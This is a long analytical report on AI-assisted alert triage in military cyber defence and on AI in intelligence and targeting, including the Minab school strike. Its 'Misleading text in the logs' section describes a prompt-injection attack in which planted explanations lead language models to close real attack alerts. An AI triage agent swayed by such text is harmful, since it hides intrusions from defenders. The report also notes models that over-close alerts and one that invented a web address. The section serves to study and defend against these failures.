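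From 27 July, utilities in at least seven states reported incidents in which attackers changed the addresses and passwords of controllers. The FBI (2026) warned that operators lost the ability to monitor and control these devices and that some of the activity degraded water operations. An earlier FBI warning, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), described attackers who manipulated the data on operators' screens. A separate sensor on the controller's traffic might expose such manipulation, since staff could compare its readings with the display.

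Air bases depend on such utilities. Hensley said in September 2025 that a base would have a week or perhaps two of generator power if an attack cut off its supply, AFCEA reported. The command had made research agreements with utilities near several important bases. Some covered sharing intelligence or defensive methods, and others could allow the command to put its own sensors on a utility's systems. The sensor agreements were harder to arrange because the Department of Homeland Security is responsible for protecting civilian utilities. Hensley suggested that cyber specialists from the Air National Guard might do some of the work.

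By September 2026 the command was speeding up its work on operational technology. With US Cyber Command, it had produced a certification standard for specialists in two months, which Guzman reports had historically taken 18 months. It was also setting up a school for the specialists and using the Joint Electric Power Range, where they can practise in realistic simulations. The Department of Energy's national laboratories were helping to make industrial control systems more secure.

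Most of these measures train people, which will help only where sensors collect data for them to examine. Guzman does not say how many control systems the command could already monitor. CROCS asked for $100 million for fiscal year 2027, five times the $20 million it received for 2026, but Host links this increase, too, mainly to the workforce. Haegley wanted military staff to lead the searches for advanced intruders, but contractors were carrying out many of these searches.

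### More sensors, more alerts

Scarfone and Mell advise organisations to switch on only a few new sensors at first. A new installation is likely to produce many false positives until staff have adjusted it, and switching on too many sensors at once can overwhelm the consoles staff use to make those adjustments.

Suppose the Air Force added one sensor at each of 600 base boundary devices and each sensor raised 1,000 alerts a day. The command's daily total would rise by 600,000, or nearly a quarter. Extra layers of sensors also produce duplicate alerts. With sensors at all three sites in the earlier example, a single attack on path 1 could raise one alert at A and another at B, and software would have to group the two.

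## How AI can sort 2.5 million alerts a day, and how it errs

A system for sorting 2.5 million alerts a day would probably work in steps, starting with those that need the least computing. It would remove duplicates, add facts about the user and the machine, group related alerts into incidents and score them. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, would then investigate the doubtful incidents, and people would handle the rest. Only the investigation needs a language model. Simple rules already do much of the grouping and scoring, though machine learning can improve both.

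### The steps before the language model

To remove duplicates, software compares a few fields, such as the rule that triggered the alert, the machine and the destination, and keeps one copy with a count. In the email example, a count of 144 identical alerts in a day, one every ten minutes, suggests a program running on its own.

The next step is to add context, because a sensor often reports only a network address, which doesn't show who was using the machine. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how analysts at a large university's SOC added this context by hand. They checked the outside address with reputation services, searched the logs for the internal machine that had contacted it, matched that machine's temporary address to a device, and matched the device to a person. They spent much of a shift copying values between browser tabs. Ordinary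 software can do these lookups without AI if the records are good.

Context matters because most false alarms come from rules that worked as intended. SOC staff interviewed by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic for *99% False Positives* attributed most of them to "benign triggers", meaning correct matches on activity that was legitimate in that organisation. An administrator running a remote-control tool at midnight sets off the same rule as an intruder running one. A record of approved maintenance could distinguish the two, which a more sensitive sensor could not do.

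Grouping then joins alerts that concern the same user, machine or period. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested this on a simulated network based on Google's published descriptions of its own network. Canale's software linked each person to their devices, accounts and programs, so a suspicious event on one also raised the estimated risk of the others. With a limit of ten false alarms a day, it found 81 per cent of the attacks that crossed several layers of the network, compared with 62 per cent without the links. The links made little difference for attacks within a single layer (66 per cent with them, 63 per cent without).

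Scoring puts the groups in order. Many SOCs use a method called risk-based alerting, which needs no training data. A crashed PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outgoing traffic may each be harmless, but all three on one computer within a day suggest an infection. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, reduced the method to five assumptions. An alert is more likely to be real if:

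- its rule has a high severity level;
- many alerts concern the same machine or user within a short time;
- those alerts come from different rules;
- alerts of its kind are rare;
- it does not recur on a regular schedule.

They tested these on eight sets of alerts from one company and four test networks. Their main measure was the chance that a randomly chosen real alert would rank above a randomly chosen harmless one. It averaged 0.92 with all five assumptions combined and 0.72 with severity alone. Guessing would give 0.5. The assumptions can mislead. The program from the forged email contacts its server every ten minutes, so the last assumption would make it look like a routine update check.

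Canale's scoring shows how such rules can combine weak evidence. Each machine or user has a risk r between 0 and 1, and each new signal with weight w changes it to

1 − (1 − r)(1 − w).

A signal's weight is its score divided by 1 + n/10, where n is the number of times a day its rule fires. Suppose two signals each have a score of 0.6. If each rule fires twice a day, each signal weighs 0.5, and together they raise the risk from 0 to 0.75, above Canale's alert threshold of 0.7. If each rule fires 90 times a day, each signal weighs 0.06 and the risk reaches only 0.12. Discounting common signals cut false alarms from 290 to 30 a day without changing the share of attacks found.

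Discounting common signals also helps intruders hide. When Canale added 300 new harmless programs a day to the simulated network, "new program" became a common signal, and the detection rate for attacks that used new malicious programs fell from 70 to 5 per cent. A separate machine-learning model that examined the program files reversed most of that drop.

### Why most of the warnings will be false

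Even a very good filter passes on some harmless alerts, and when real attacks are rare enough, nearly all the alerts it passes on are harmless. People commit the base-rate fallacy when they judge a test by its accuracy and ignore how rare its target is. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies this point to network defence and concludes that the false-alarm rate, more than the ability to recognise attacks, limits what an intrusion detection system can do.

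Precision is the share of the alerts passed on that come from real intrusions:

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, the share of all alerts that are real; d is the share of real alerts that the filter passes on; and f is the false-positive rate, the share of harmless alerts that it passes on.

The figures in this example are assumptions, apart from Hensley's total of 2.5 million. Suppose 250 of the day's alerts are real, so b is 0.01 per cent. A filter that catches 99 per cent of the real alerts passes on about 248. If it also passes on 1 per cent of the harmless ones, that adds about 25,000. Staff receive about 25,250 alerts, of which just under 1 per cent are real. At 30 minutes each, these would take about 12,600 hours a day, which would require nearly 1,600 analysts on eight-hour shifts every day of the year, or half of the 688th Cyberspace Wing. Even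 at ten minutes each, they would take about 4,200 hours a day.

Catching every real alert instead of 99 per cent would barely change the precision, which would rise from 0.98 to 0.99 per cent. Reducing the false-positive rate changes it a great deal:

| Harmless alerts wrongly passed on | Alerts passed on per day | Share that are real | Analyst hours per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25,250 | 1% | 12,600 |
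| 0.1% | 2,750 | 9% | 1,370 |
| 0.01% | 500 | 50% | 250 |

For half of the alerts passed on to be real, the filter can therefore get only about one harmless alert in 10,000 wrong.

The assumed base rate has some support. Yang, Chen and colleagues measured the alerts at a working SOC in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*. According to a summary of such measurements in *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a real SOC saw between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and 0.01 per cent of them came from true attacks. Another 27 per cent came from attempts that did not lead to a compromise, and 49 per cent were correct matches on legitimate activity. The command's own mix may be quite different. The definition of a real alert also matters. If failed attempts counted as real and made up the same 27 per cent of the command's alerts, it would have about 675,000 real alerts a day and excellent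 precision, but nobody could read them all.

Tests of AI triage often use a far higher share of real attacks than a SOC would see, which inflates the measured precision. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2025, judged 100 alerts, half of them real. It recognised all 50 real alerts and wrongly flagged 4 of the 50 harmless ones, so 93 per cent of the alerts it flagged were real. With the same error rates at the assumed base rate, it would flag 200,000 harmless alerts a day, and only about one flagged alert in 800 would be real. Newer models may well do better, but a test with 50 harmless alerts is too small to show it. A tester would need to run about 30,000 harmless alerts without an error to establish with 95 per cent confidence that a filter's false-positive rate is below 0.01 per cent.

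### What it would cost to read everything

Companies charge for language models by the token, a unit of text that is often part of a word. If each alert took 2,000 tokens, processing all 2.5 million would take 5 billion tokens a day. The table uses list prices from Anthropic's *Pricing* and Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* as of November 2026.

| Model | Price per million input tokens | Cost per day |
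|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $500 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | $0.25 | $1,250 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | $1.50 | $7,500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40,000 |

A 100-token reply to each alert would add $125 a day with Haiku and $5,000 with Opus. Even with those replies, Haiku would cost less than $250,000 a year, far below the $42 million a year that the Air Force could spend on ELICSAR, the platform that holds its logs. By the end of 2026, the price of having a model read every alert was therefore no longer a strong reason to filter them first.

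Investigating an alert costs much more than reading it, because the model has to search logs, read the results and often search again. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the better systems. Using GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, it processed about 34,000 tokens per alert, at a cost of $0.109. For 2.5 million alerts a day, that comes to about $270,000 a day, or $100 million a year. Each investigation took 12.7 seconds, so about 370 would have to run at the same time to keep up.

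Simple filters are also much faster than language models. On a single processor core, Canale's methods handled between about 44,000 and a million events a second, while a language model took from 0.9 to 6.1 seconds per alert. In the tests of language models, the early steps reduced about 422,500 events a day to 4,732 signals and then to 85 alerts for the model. The command could not expect the same reduction from its 2.5 million alerts, because alerts are already fewer than events.

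The quality of the early steps affects the results as well as the cost. On one simulated network, Canale placed the same model, Gemini 4, behind two filters. The whole system kept 37 per cent of the attacks with the simpler filter and 67 per cent with the better one, with 3.3 false alarms a day in both cases. So the command might gain more from better grouping and scoring than from a more expensive language model.

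List prices apply to commercial cloud services, and a system approved for classified alerts could cost considerably more. But some useful models don't need a large data centre. Banstola and colleagues ran their model on a single machine inside the SOC, so no sensitive data left the university's network.

### How well AI triage has done in tests

Tsegai and colleagues, three academics and a researcher at Google, replayed four days of recorded network activity, including a multi-stage attack. They took 1,247 alerts from this activity, 225 of them related to the attack. For each alert, the AI had to decide what to look up in the logs, then close the alert or pass it to an analyst.

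The first five methods tested, all common ways of using GPT-4.1, each missed at least 40 per cent of the attack alerts. The best was the simplest, in which the model ran up to three searches and then decided. Asking the model to review its own work made the results worse. One such method corrected 25 wrong decisions but reversed 132 right ones.

The researchers' own design, AIDA, splits the work between several AI agents. One gathers evidence and reaches a verdict. A second, which sees the evidence but not the first one's reasoning, looks for contradictions and gaps. A third decides or asks for more evidence. AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1 per cent, and escalated 230 alerts, 12 of them harmless. Cross-checking between agents may explain only part of the improvement, because on a smaller set of 300 alerts the first agent alone did nearly as well as all three, with less than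 a fifth of the tokens.

The test was also easier than it appears from the results. Two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts, and in this sample neither rule fired on harmless activity. With hindsight, a one-line filter that passed on only the alerts from those two rules would have missed five attack alerts and raised no false alarms, a better result than AIDA's. AIDA still did well on a second recording with other attacks, where it missed 1 of 20 attack alerts.

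AIDA's error rates show why it should run after a first filter. It wrongly passed on 12 of 1,022 harmless alerts, or 1.2 per cent. At that rate, if it checked all 2.5 million alerts in the earlier example, it would raise about 29,000 false alarms a day, and fewer than 1 in 100 of the alerts it passed on would be real. If it checked only the 25,250 alerts left by the first filter, it would pass on about 530, of which 240 would be real. Reviewing those at 30 minutes per alert would take about 33 analysts, and the computing would cost less than $3,000 a day. This estimate is optimistic, because the harmless alerts that get through a first filter are likely to be those that look most like attacks.

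Canale's results are less favourable to language models. When Gemini models judged every alert that the scoring step produced, they closed about 90 per cent of the false ones. But they also closed every alert for between 12 and 17 of the 39 attacks that the scoring had detected. Canale counts whole attacks because one attack can raise several alerts, and the defenders need to see only one of them. By the same reasoning, a filter that loses two or three of 250 real alerts may not miss any intrusions.

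These two studies used recorded or simulated networks. Banstola and colleagues spent 14 months inside a working SOC, where two of them served as analysts and built an AI assistant that gathered evidence and drafted reports. Six other analysts used it on 108 cases between April and July 2026. They reused at least part of its text in 91 per cent of cases but kept its verdict in only 67 per cent. Much of the difference came from the 40 cases that the assistant labelled uncertain, 26 of which analysts closed as harmless. Fifteen of those 26 were the same alert about a tool that analysts knew students often ran on their own devices, information the assistant did not have.

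The researchers estimate that the assistant saved its three main users 30 to 50 per cent of their time. This figure is rough because the analysts guessed how long cases took without the assistant. With it, the median time per case was between 8 and 21 minutes, and one of the three was slower than the 8 minutes they had guessed for a routine case without it. Analysts also chose which cases to give the assistant, and nobody independently checked the final verdicts, so the study can't show how many attacks the analysts and the assistant missed.

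Each of these three studies tested a system that its authors had designed, and none evaluated a commercial triage product. Microsoft tested a tool it sells in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), so its figures need more caution. In that study, 167 outside security analysts sorted emails that employees had reported as suspicious, and were randomly assigned to work with or without Microsoft's AI agent. Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as those without it.

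That figure depends on favourable conditions. The agent made no mistakes on the 93 emails used, only 11 of which were malicious. Bono estimates a gain of 3.1 times if a fifth of emails are malicious and the agent's precision and detection rate are both 80 per cent. Most of the improvement came from not showing analysts the emails the agent considered harmless. Malicious emails were also about a thousand times more common in this sample than real alerts in the worked example, so the trial provides little evidence of how well the agent would handle the command's alerts.

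### Attacks that the software closes

An alert that software wrongly passes on takes up some of an analyst's time, but one it wrongly closes may never be checked again. Tsegai and colleagues found that language models often closed attack alerts after searches that returned nothing. One common method closed 99 per cent of attack alerts when its searches were empty and 30 per cent when at least one search found records. An empty result may mean only that the model searched for the wrong thing. AIDA therefore requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to pass it on, and it made about twice as many searches before closing one.

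Another remedy is to restrict which alerts the model may close. In Canale's complete system, fixed rules send the riskiest alerts straight to people, and the model may close the others only when it reports high confidence. On three simulated networks, the early steps detected 127 of 209 attacks. The rules guaranteed that 102 of these reached a person, and Gemini 4 lost none of the remaining 25, while false alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. On three new networks, it lost 4 of the 23 attacks left to it. The early steps lost more attacks than the model did, missing 82 of the first 209.

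Random spot checks of the alerts an AI filter closes would find almost no real ones, because real alerts are so rare. The filter in the worked example closes about 2.5 million alerts a day, of which two or three are real. If staff checked 1,000 closed alerts a day at random, they would find a real one about once every three years. Even if the filter missed half of all real alerts, they would find one only about every three weeks.

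Simulated attacks are a better test, because staff know what the system should have found. A team can harmlessly imitate an intrusion on the live network and see whether any of the resulting alerts reach an analyst. Hunts by cyber protection teams are another check, because they do not depend on alerts.

### Models and rules that go out of date

Machine learning depends on past examples, but attackers and networks change. Canale left ten of the 26 attack types out of the system's development, then tested the system on them. The best scoring method's detection rate fell from 97 to 30 per cent, and hand-written rules did no better. The complete system, with Gemini 4 at the end, found 17 per cent of these unfamiliar attacks. On a real log from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Canale's methods, limited to ten false alarms a day, only once detected the activity of a team playing the attacker.

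Further training can make the language model better or worse. Canale trained a small model on labelled alerts, and it wrongly closed 36 per cent of the alerts from unfamiliar attacks. Further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, raised the error rate to between 43 and 86 per cent over six attempts, probably because the rewards favoured closing alerts too strongly. A second round of ordinary training on the same examples lowered the rate to 13 per cent. An organisation that tested its model only on familiar attacks would have missed most of this.

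A model can start to raise too many alerts even if it still ranks threats well. Canale set a malware detector to flag 0.1 per cent of harmless files, but it flagged 0.35 and 0.62 per cent in two of the following eleven months. If a filter for the command's 2.5 million daily alerts drifted by a similar amount, it would raise thousands more false alarms a day. Monthly retraining kept detection high, and operators can track the number of alerts to see early when a model needs retraining.

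Detection rules also become outdated. When a rule produces false positives, staff add exceptions to it, and *The Exclusion Ratchet* found that these exceptions accumulate and tend to stay in place. An exception for a legitimate program may remain after the program is gone, and an intruder who imitates that program will then go unnoticed. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) repeats a criticism of machine-learning triage as an "end of pipe" solution, which leaves the noisy rules unchanged. But narrowing those rules with exceptions can create permanent blind spots, so each exception should probably have an expiry date.

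### Analysts who defer to the machine

Hensley wanted people to make the difficult judgements, which assumes they would still notice the software's errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on automated results and to discount information that contradicts them. Its strength seems to vary with the task, the screen design and how accountable people are for the outcome.

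Microsoft's trial measured this directly. The agent had made no real mistakes on the emails, so Bono inserted some false verdicts with plausible explanations. When the agent labelled a malicious email harmless, 46 per cent of the analysts who saw its verdict missed the threat, compared with 17 per cent of those who worked without the agent. Labelling harmless emails malicious had no clear effect. Bono had told the analysts that the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were right 95 per cent of the time, which gave them some reason to trust it, but a SOC would presumably give its staff similar information.

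Bono concludes that having people check the emails the agent classes as harmless brings little benefit, and the product already closes those emails automatically. The trial's numbers make this less clear. If the agent recognised 80 per cent of malicious emails, analysts who saw only the emails it flagged would find about 70 per cent of the malicious ones. Analysts who checked everything would find about 81 per cent, because even the less attentive analysts caught just over half of the agent's mistakes. The command cannot check everything, but it could still have people check the most important machines and accounts, regardless of the software's verdict.

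People who decide before they see the AI's recommendation rely on it less, according to research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). Deciding first takes time, so it would suit a list of 500 alerts better than one of 25,000. Explanations of the AI's answer can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the work alone.

The university study supports making answers easy to check. Analysts hardly used the assistant until the researchers added screenshots of the original sources, which the model could not have invented. The assistant's text was harder to trust. It once named a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result, and an analyst discovered this only by asking where the address came from.

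Human review also causes some attacks to be missed, because any reviewer who can close alerts will sometimes close real ones. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) calculates the effect with a mathematical model in which analysts recognise 90 per cent of real attacks. Compared with minimal review, having them check every alert reduces the false-alarm probability from 12.6 to 0.7 per cent, but it also reduces the share of attacks detected from 97.1 to 88.5 per cent. The exact numbers depend on the model's assumptions.

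### Misleading text in the logs

Logs contain text written by outsiders. A web server, for example, records part of what each visitor's browser sends. If a language model reads those logs, an attacker can send the server text meant for the model.

Canale tested this on the simulated network. Direct orders to the model rarely worked, and Gemini 4 closed no case because of them. Innocent-sounding explanations for the suspicious activity worked better, especially when the attacker could see the verdict and try again. The cheaper of the two models closed 56 per cent of the targeted attacks within eight attempts, not counting those it would have closed anyway. Gemini 4 closed 17 per cent within four attempts, or 8 per cent when the rules restricted what it could close. Real attackers would seldom see the verdict, although they might guess it from whether anyone reacted.

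Canale's system had already instructed the models to treat everything in the logs as untrusted data. That doesn't solve the problem, because the model must still judge whether an explanation in the logs is true. A safer approach is to compare the explanation with a record that the attacker cannot change, such as the organisation's own list of approved maintenance work. Limiting the model's authority also helps. In the complete system, an attacker who planted explanations and had four rounds of feedback failed to hide any of the seven attacks tested, though seven is a small number. The scoring step is harder to mislead this way because it does not consider written explanations, so an alert that already has a high score goes to a person regardless of the text.

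## AI for intelligence analysis and targeting

The command's other two priorities in 2024 were the Distributed Common Ground System (DCGS) and targeting. In both, as with the 2.5 million alerts, sensors collect more than people can examine. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, said one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day's images from its satellites. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites this example.

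AI can also narrow the search in intelligence analysis and targeting. The most harmful error in targeting is helping people approve a strike on the wrong place, whereas in network defense it is filtering out a real intrusion.

### From the aircraft to the analyst

DCGS links sites around the world where airmen analyse what aircraft and other sensors collect. According to Air Combat Command's *Air Force Distributed Common Ground System* (2025), it grew out of a system the Air Force set up in Virginia in 1992. The Air Force sent that system, housed in 27 movable shelters, to Saudi Arabia and Guantanamo Bay. It now sends the data to the analysts instead. Some sites combine several kinds of intelligence, while others mainly analyse intercepted signals. The 480th Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance Wing leads the operation, and the active-duty airmen who work on it belong to the Sixteenth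 Air Force.

An MQ-9 drone, one of the sources listed in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Distributed Common Ground System*, might film a row of trucks. The video goes to a DCGS site, where an analyst identifies the vehicles and compares them with earlier images. If another aircraft has picked up radio signals from the same area, a signals analyst tries to work out where they came from and what equipment sent them, and someone transcribes and translates any speech. The video and the signals together might show that the trucks belong to an air-defence unit. The analysts then report to the air component, the headquarters that directs air operations for a combatant command.

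For most of the system's history, the two analysts might never have compared their findings because each worked on the data from one aircraft. "You could be staring at an open-source answer to your question," Lieutenant Colonel Paul Stump said in Carriere's *AF DCGS AET shift provides tailored analysis to Air Components*, but the job was to report on the MQ-9's data. The Air Force began moving to mixed teams in 2019 and completed the change in 2025. Each team now works on a problem and can use any useful source, including space sensors.

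The old system also judged analysts by how many reports they produced, although Stump said others often did not use the reports as the analysts expected. By that measure, an AI tool that doubled the number of reports would have looked successful. Under the new system, a tool has to help answer a commander's question, which is harder to measure.

### Finding, translating and summarising

The best-established use of AI in this work is finding objects in images. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said the service first used AI in 2021 in a live "kill chain", the series of steps from finding a target to striking it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI Algorithms Deployed in Kill Chain Target Recognition*. The software helped recognise targets, and its use involved DCGS and an air operations center. Kendall gave no details of the mission.

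An official quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine said that instead of searching 700 square kilometres of imagery, an analyst can check the places that the computer has picked out. That area contains 70,000 squares, each 100 metres across. If 20 of them contained a missile launcher, a model that found 18 and wrongly marked one in every 1,000 empty squares would give the analyst 88 squares to check. Only about a fifth of those would contain a launcher, but the analyst could look at all 88 in a morning. The analyst would miss the other two launchers because the model had not marked their squares.

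Intercepted speech is harder to check at a glance. AI can transcribe it and translate it into English, but noise, dialect and code words cause errors in both steps, and one missed "not" can reverse the meaning. It is probably safer to use AI to rank recordings so that linguists listen to the most important ones first.

Language models can also search across sources. According to CSIS, Sean Batir, a former technology chief for the Pentagon's Maven programme, said they can take in thousands of detections from image-recognition software and find patterns over time. They can also summarise documents and suggest courses of action. But if an important note is in a database the model cannot reach, the summary will leave it out, and the reader may have no sign that anything is missing.

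### What the Air Force has in use

Hensley's predecessor, Lieutenant General Kevin Kennedy, expected defensive cyber and ISR to be the first of the command's missions to use AI. Defense Daily's *16th Air Force Commander*, which covers a November 2023 talk, describes the two main uses as blocking the flow of information from compromised sources and sorting ISR data for analysts. Starting with sorting makes sense because an analyst can correct a badly sorted item before anyone acts on it.

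Little public evidence shows what followed in DCGS itself. According to Carriere, analysts were "learning and leveraging" AI and automation tools at the time of the 2025 change, but Carriere names no product and gives no results.

In July 2026, the defence contractor Leidos won an order worth up to $717 million over five years to support Air Combat Command's ISR operations. *Leidos Books Potential $717M Air Force ISR Operations Support Task Order* (Edwards, 2026) describes the work as expertise, intelligence analysis, threat mitigation, training and other support at more than 35 locations. The work does not include AI development, and Leidos had held the previous contract since 2019. The order shows that the Air Force was still paying for a great deal of human analysis.

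The clearest example of AI in use is the Maven Smart System, which serves the whole US military. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Its main software supplier is Palantir, a data-analysis company. The system puts data from many sources on one map, and in 2024 the version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179. Image-recognition models mark possible targets with yellow boxes, which people are supposed to check. A user can then select a target, compare the available aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the strike and watch its effects.

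Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS reports widespread use in every military service. In March 2026, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the Pentagon's budget. The 2027 budget request included $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system. In Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief said that by September 2026 every combatant command was using Maven and it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. These figures do not show how much DCGS analysts use it.

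Most published measures of Maven's performance concern speed or staffing. In Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting team of about 20 people using Maven matched a team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. The comparison doesn't measure how often either team chose the wrong target.

### How a building becomes a target

The Sixteenth Air Force supports targeting by other headquarters. Speaking in 2022, after about 60 days in command, Kennedy described its support for air commanders around the world in AFA's *ASC22 The Digital Domain Intelligence Operations and Targeting* (2023).

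How much time staff have to check a target depends on whether it can move. A missile launcher on a road may be gone within minutes. A building can stay on a list for years, and the military calls it a deliberate target if planners select it in advance. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, drew on interviews with former military leaders to describe the usual checks:

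1. Intelligence staff study the site with satellite images and other sources.
2. The site goes on a target list, which military lawyers examine. If anyone identifies it as a school, it comes off.
3. In the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, people review the target again to confirm that it is legitimate.
4. If they notice an anomaly, they normally ask for a closer review, in which image-recognition software compares old and new pictures.

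The fourth check depends heavily on the third. Reviewers who see only the current image and an old description may find nothing odd, so they never ask for the comparison that would reveal a change. Responsibility is also spread across several agencies, and many officers would have had a duty to verify the data, according to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*. Each person may therefore assume that someone else has checked.

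### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that it killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. Other counts differ, and Iranian state media reported 182 deaths. US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. Central Command directed the operation, so the case is evidence about Central Command's targeting, not the Sixteenth Air Force's work.

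The school stood beside or within a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and US intelligence had once classified the building as a military site. Its use had changed years before. Satellite images show separate entrances appearing between mid-2015 and early 2016, and an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017, according to a Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

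At least one American analyst recorded the changes in 2019, but the note never reached the people choosing targets because the systems did not communicate, according to The Decoder, citing a Los Angeles Times investigation. Three sources told CNN that senior officers had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

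AI's role in the error is disputed. *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times article reprinted by the Oman Observer, reports that officials said in March that the error was unlikely to have come from new technology. Albergotti's sources went further and blamed people alone. They thought AI would probably have avoided the mistake, since comparing images or even searching the internet could have revealed the school.

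Reports in September described a larger role for AI in the strike. Pentagon investigators found that some Central Command staff had relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information, according to the Chinese news site ifeng's *Pentagon investigators: a series of US errors led to the attack on an Iranian primary school* (2026). Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence. In October, EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site as a target.

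Maven could have recommended the site simply because the database still listed it as military, which would reconcile these accounts. In that case, the error began with people and old data, and the software worked as designed, but staff relied on it for a check it did not perform. The headline of IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) is therefore too simple. The article's summary also lists outdated intelligence and cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm.

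The role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, is even less clear. The Decoder reports that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times article says Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Neither account establishes that Claude had anything to do with the school.

The Pentagon could settle some of this by publishing its findings. Investigators submitted them to Central Command in April, according to CNN's report in Egypt Independent, and in May the head of Central Command said the full investigation was "coming to an end". In October, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that officials intended to hold the findings until after the November elections. The Pentagon had still not released them as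 of 26 November. The public explanation of the strike therefore rests largely on leaks and anonymous officials, some of whom may have reasons to blame the software or to defend it.

### Errors that nobody can undo

Network defenders often get a second chance when software wrongly dismisses an alert. The logs usually remain, and another sensor may catch the intruder, or a cyber protection team may find and remove the intruder's malware weeks later. Recovery is not certain, because the intruder may have stolen secrets or damaged equipment by then. A strike on the wrong building cannot be undone, and later checks can only help prevent another.

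A targeting tool should therefore need stronger evidence to keep a site on the list than to send it back for review, and any doubt should be enough to send it back. This is the reverse of an alert filter, which should need stronger evidence to close an alert than to pass it on. A search that finds nothing can mislead here, as it does in alert triage. If a search of Central Command's data had turned up no school, that would have proved little about Minab, because the 2019 note was in another system.

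Some safeguards would not need advanced AI. Ordinary software could block any target that nobody had verified in, say, the past six months. Staff could also compare old and new images of every deliberate target, instead of waiting for a reviewer to notice something odd. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent such harm and so do not get them.

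Careful checking takes time, which Maven is supposed to save. If a full recheck took two hours per target, 1,000 targets would need 2,000 hours, or 250 eight-hour shifts. That is manageable for a list that planners have had for years, but harder once a war is under way. US and Israeli forces had struck 13,000 targets after a month, or about 430 a day, and rechecking that many would take more than 100 people every day. A team of 20, like the one in the Army exercises, could recheck only 80 a day.

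## Funding, organisation and contracts, late 2024 to August 2026

Hensley described two ways to pay for the new sensors and AI tools: the Pentagon's normal budget and the unfunded priorities list.

In the normal budget process, a command submits its needs to the Air Force, which weighs them against its other priorities and sends the most important ones forward for the president's budget request. Congress then decides how much to provide. The services do much of this work more than a year before the money becomes available, so a need first raised in September 2024 came late for fiscal 2026, which began on 1 October 2025.

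The unfunded priorities list covers needs left out of the annual budget request. The law requires the services to send one to Congress each year after the request comes out, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force, Space Force seek $16B extra for FY26 ‘unfunded priorities’*. Congress may add money for any item but does not have to. Hensley told Albon that the command wanted to move faster than the normal budget allowed, would probably use the list, and could have a request ready for fiscal 2026.

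The fiscal 2026 list, which appeared in July 2025, had no line for network sensors or AI tools. *Air Force FY26 UPL* (U.S. Air Force, 2025) listed $9.95 billion of needs, including about $4.15 billion for missiles and bombs. Most of the rest was for construction, building repairs and spare parts. The closest items were $8 million to connect VIP aircraft to the Starlink satellite internet service and $10 million for a satellite communications building on Guam.

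The fiscal 2027 list was even shorter, with only 41 construction projects worth $1.7 billion, according to Breaking Defense's *No unfunded requirements in FY27, say some services, COCOMs*. Several other services and commands told Congress they had no unfunded needs, because the Pentagon's main request had grown to $1.5 trillion.

Neither list gives reasons for leaving anything out. The command may never have submitted the item, or the Air Force may have ranked it below munitions. The normal budget may also have already included the sensors, in which case they did not belong on the list.

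### A sensor programme that already existed

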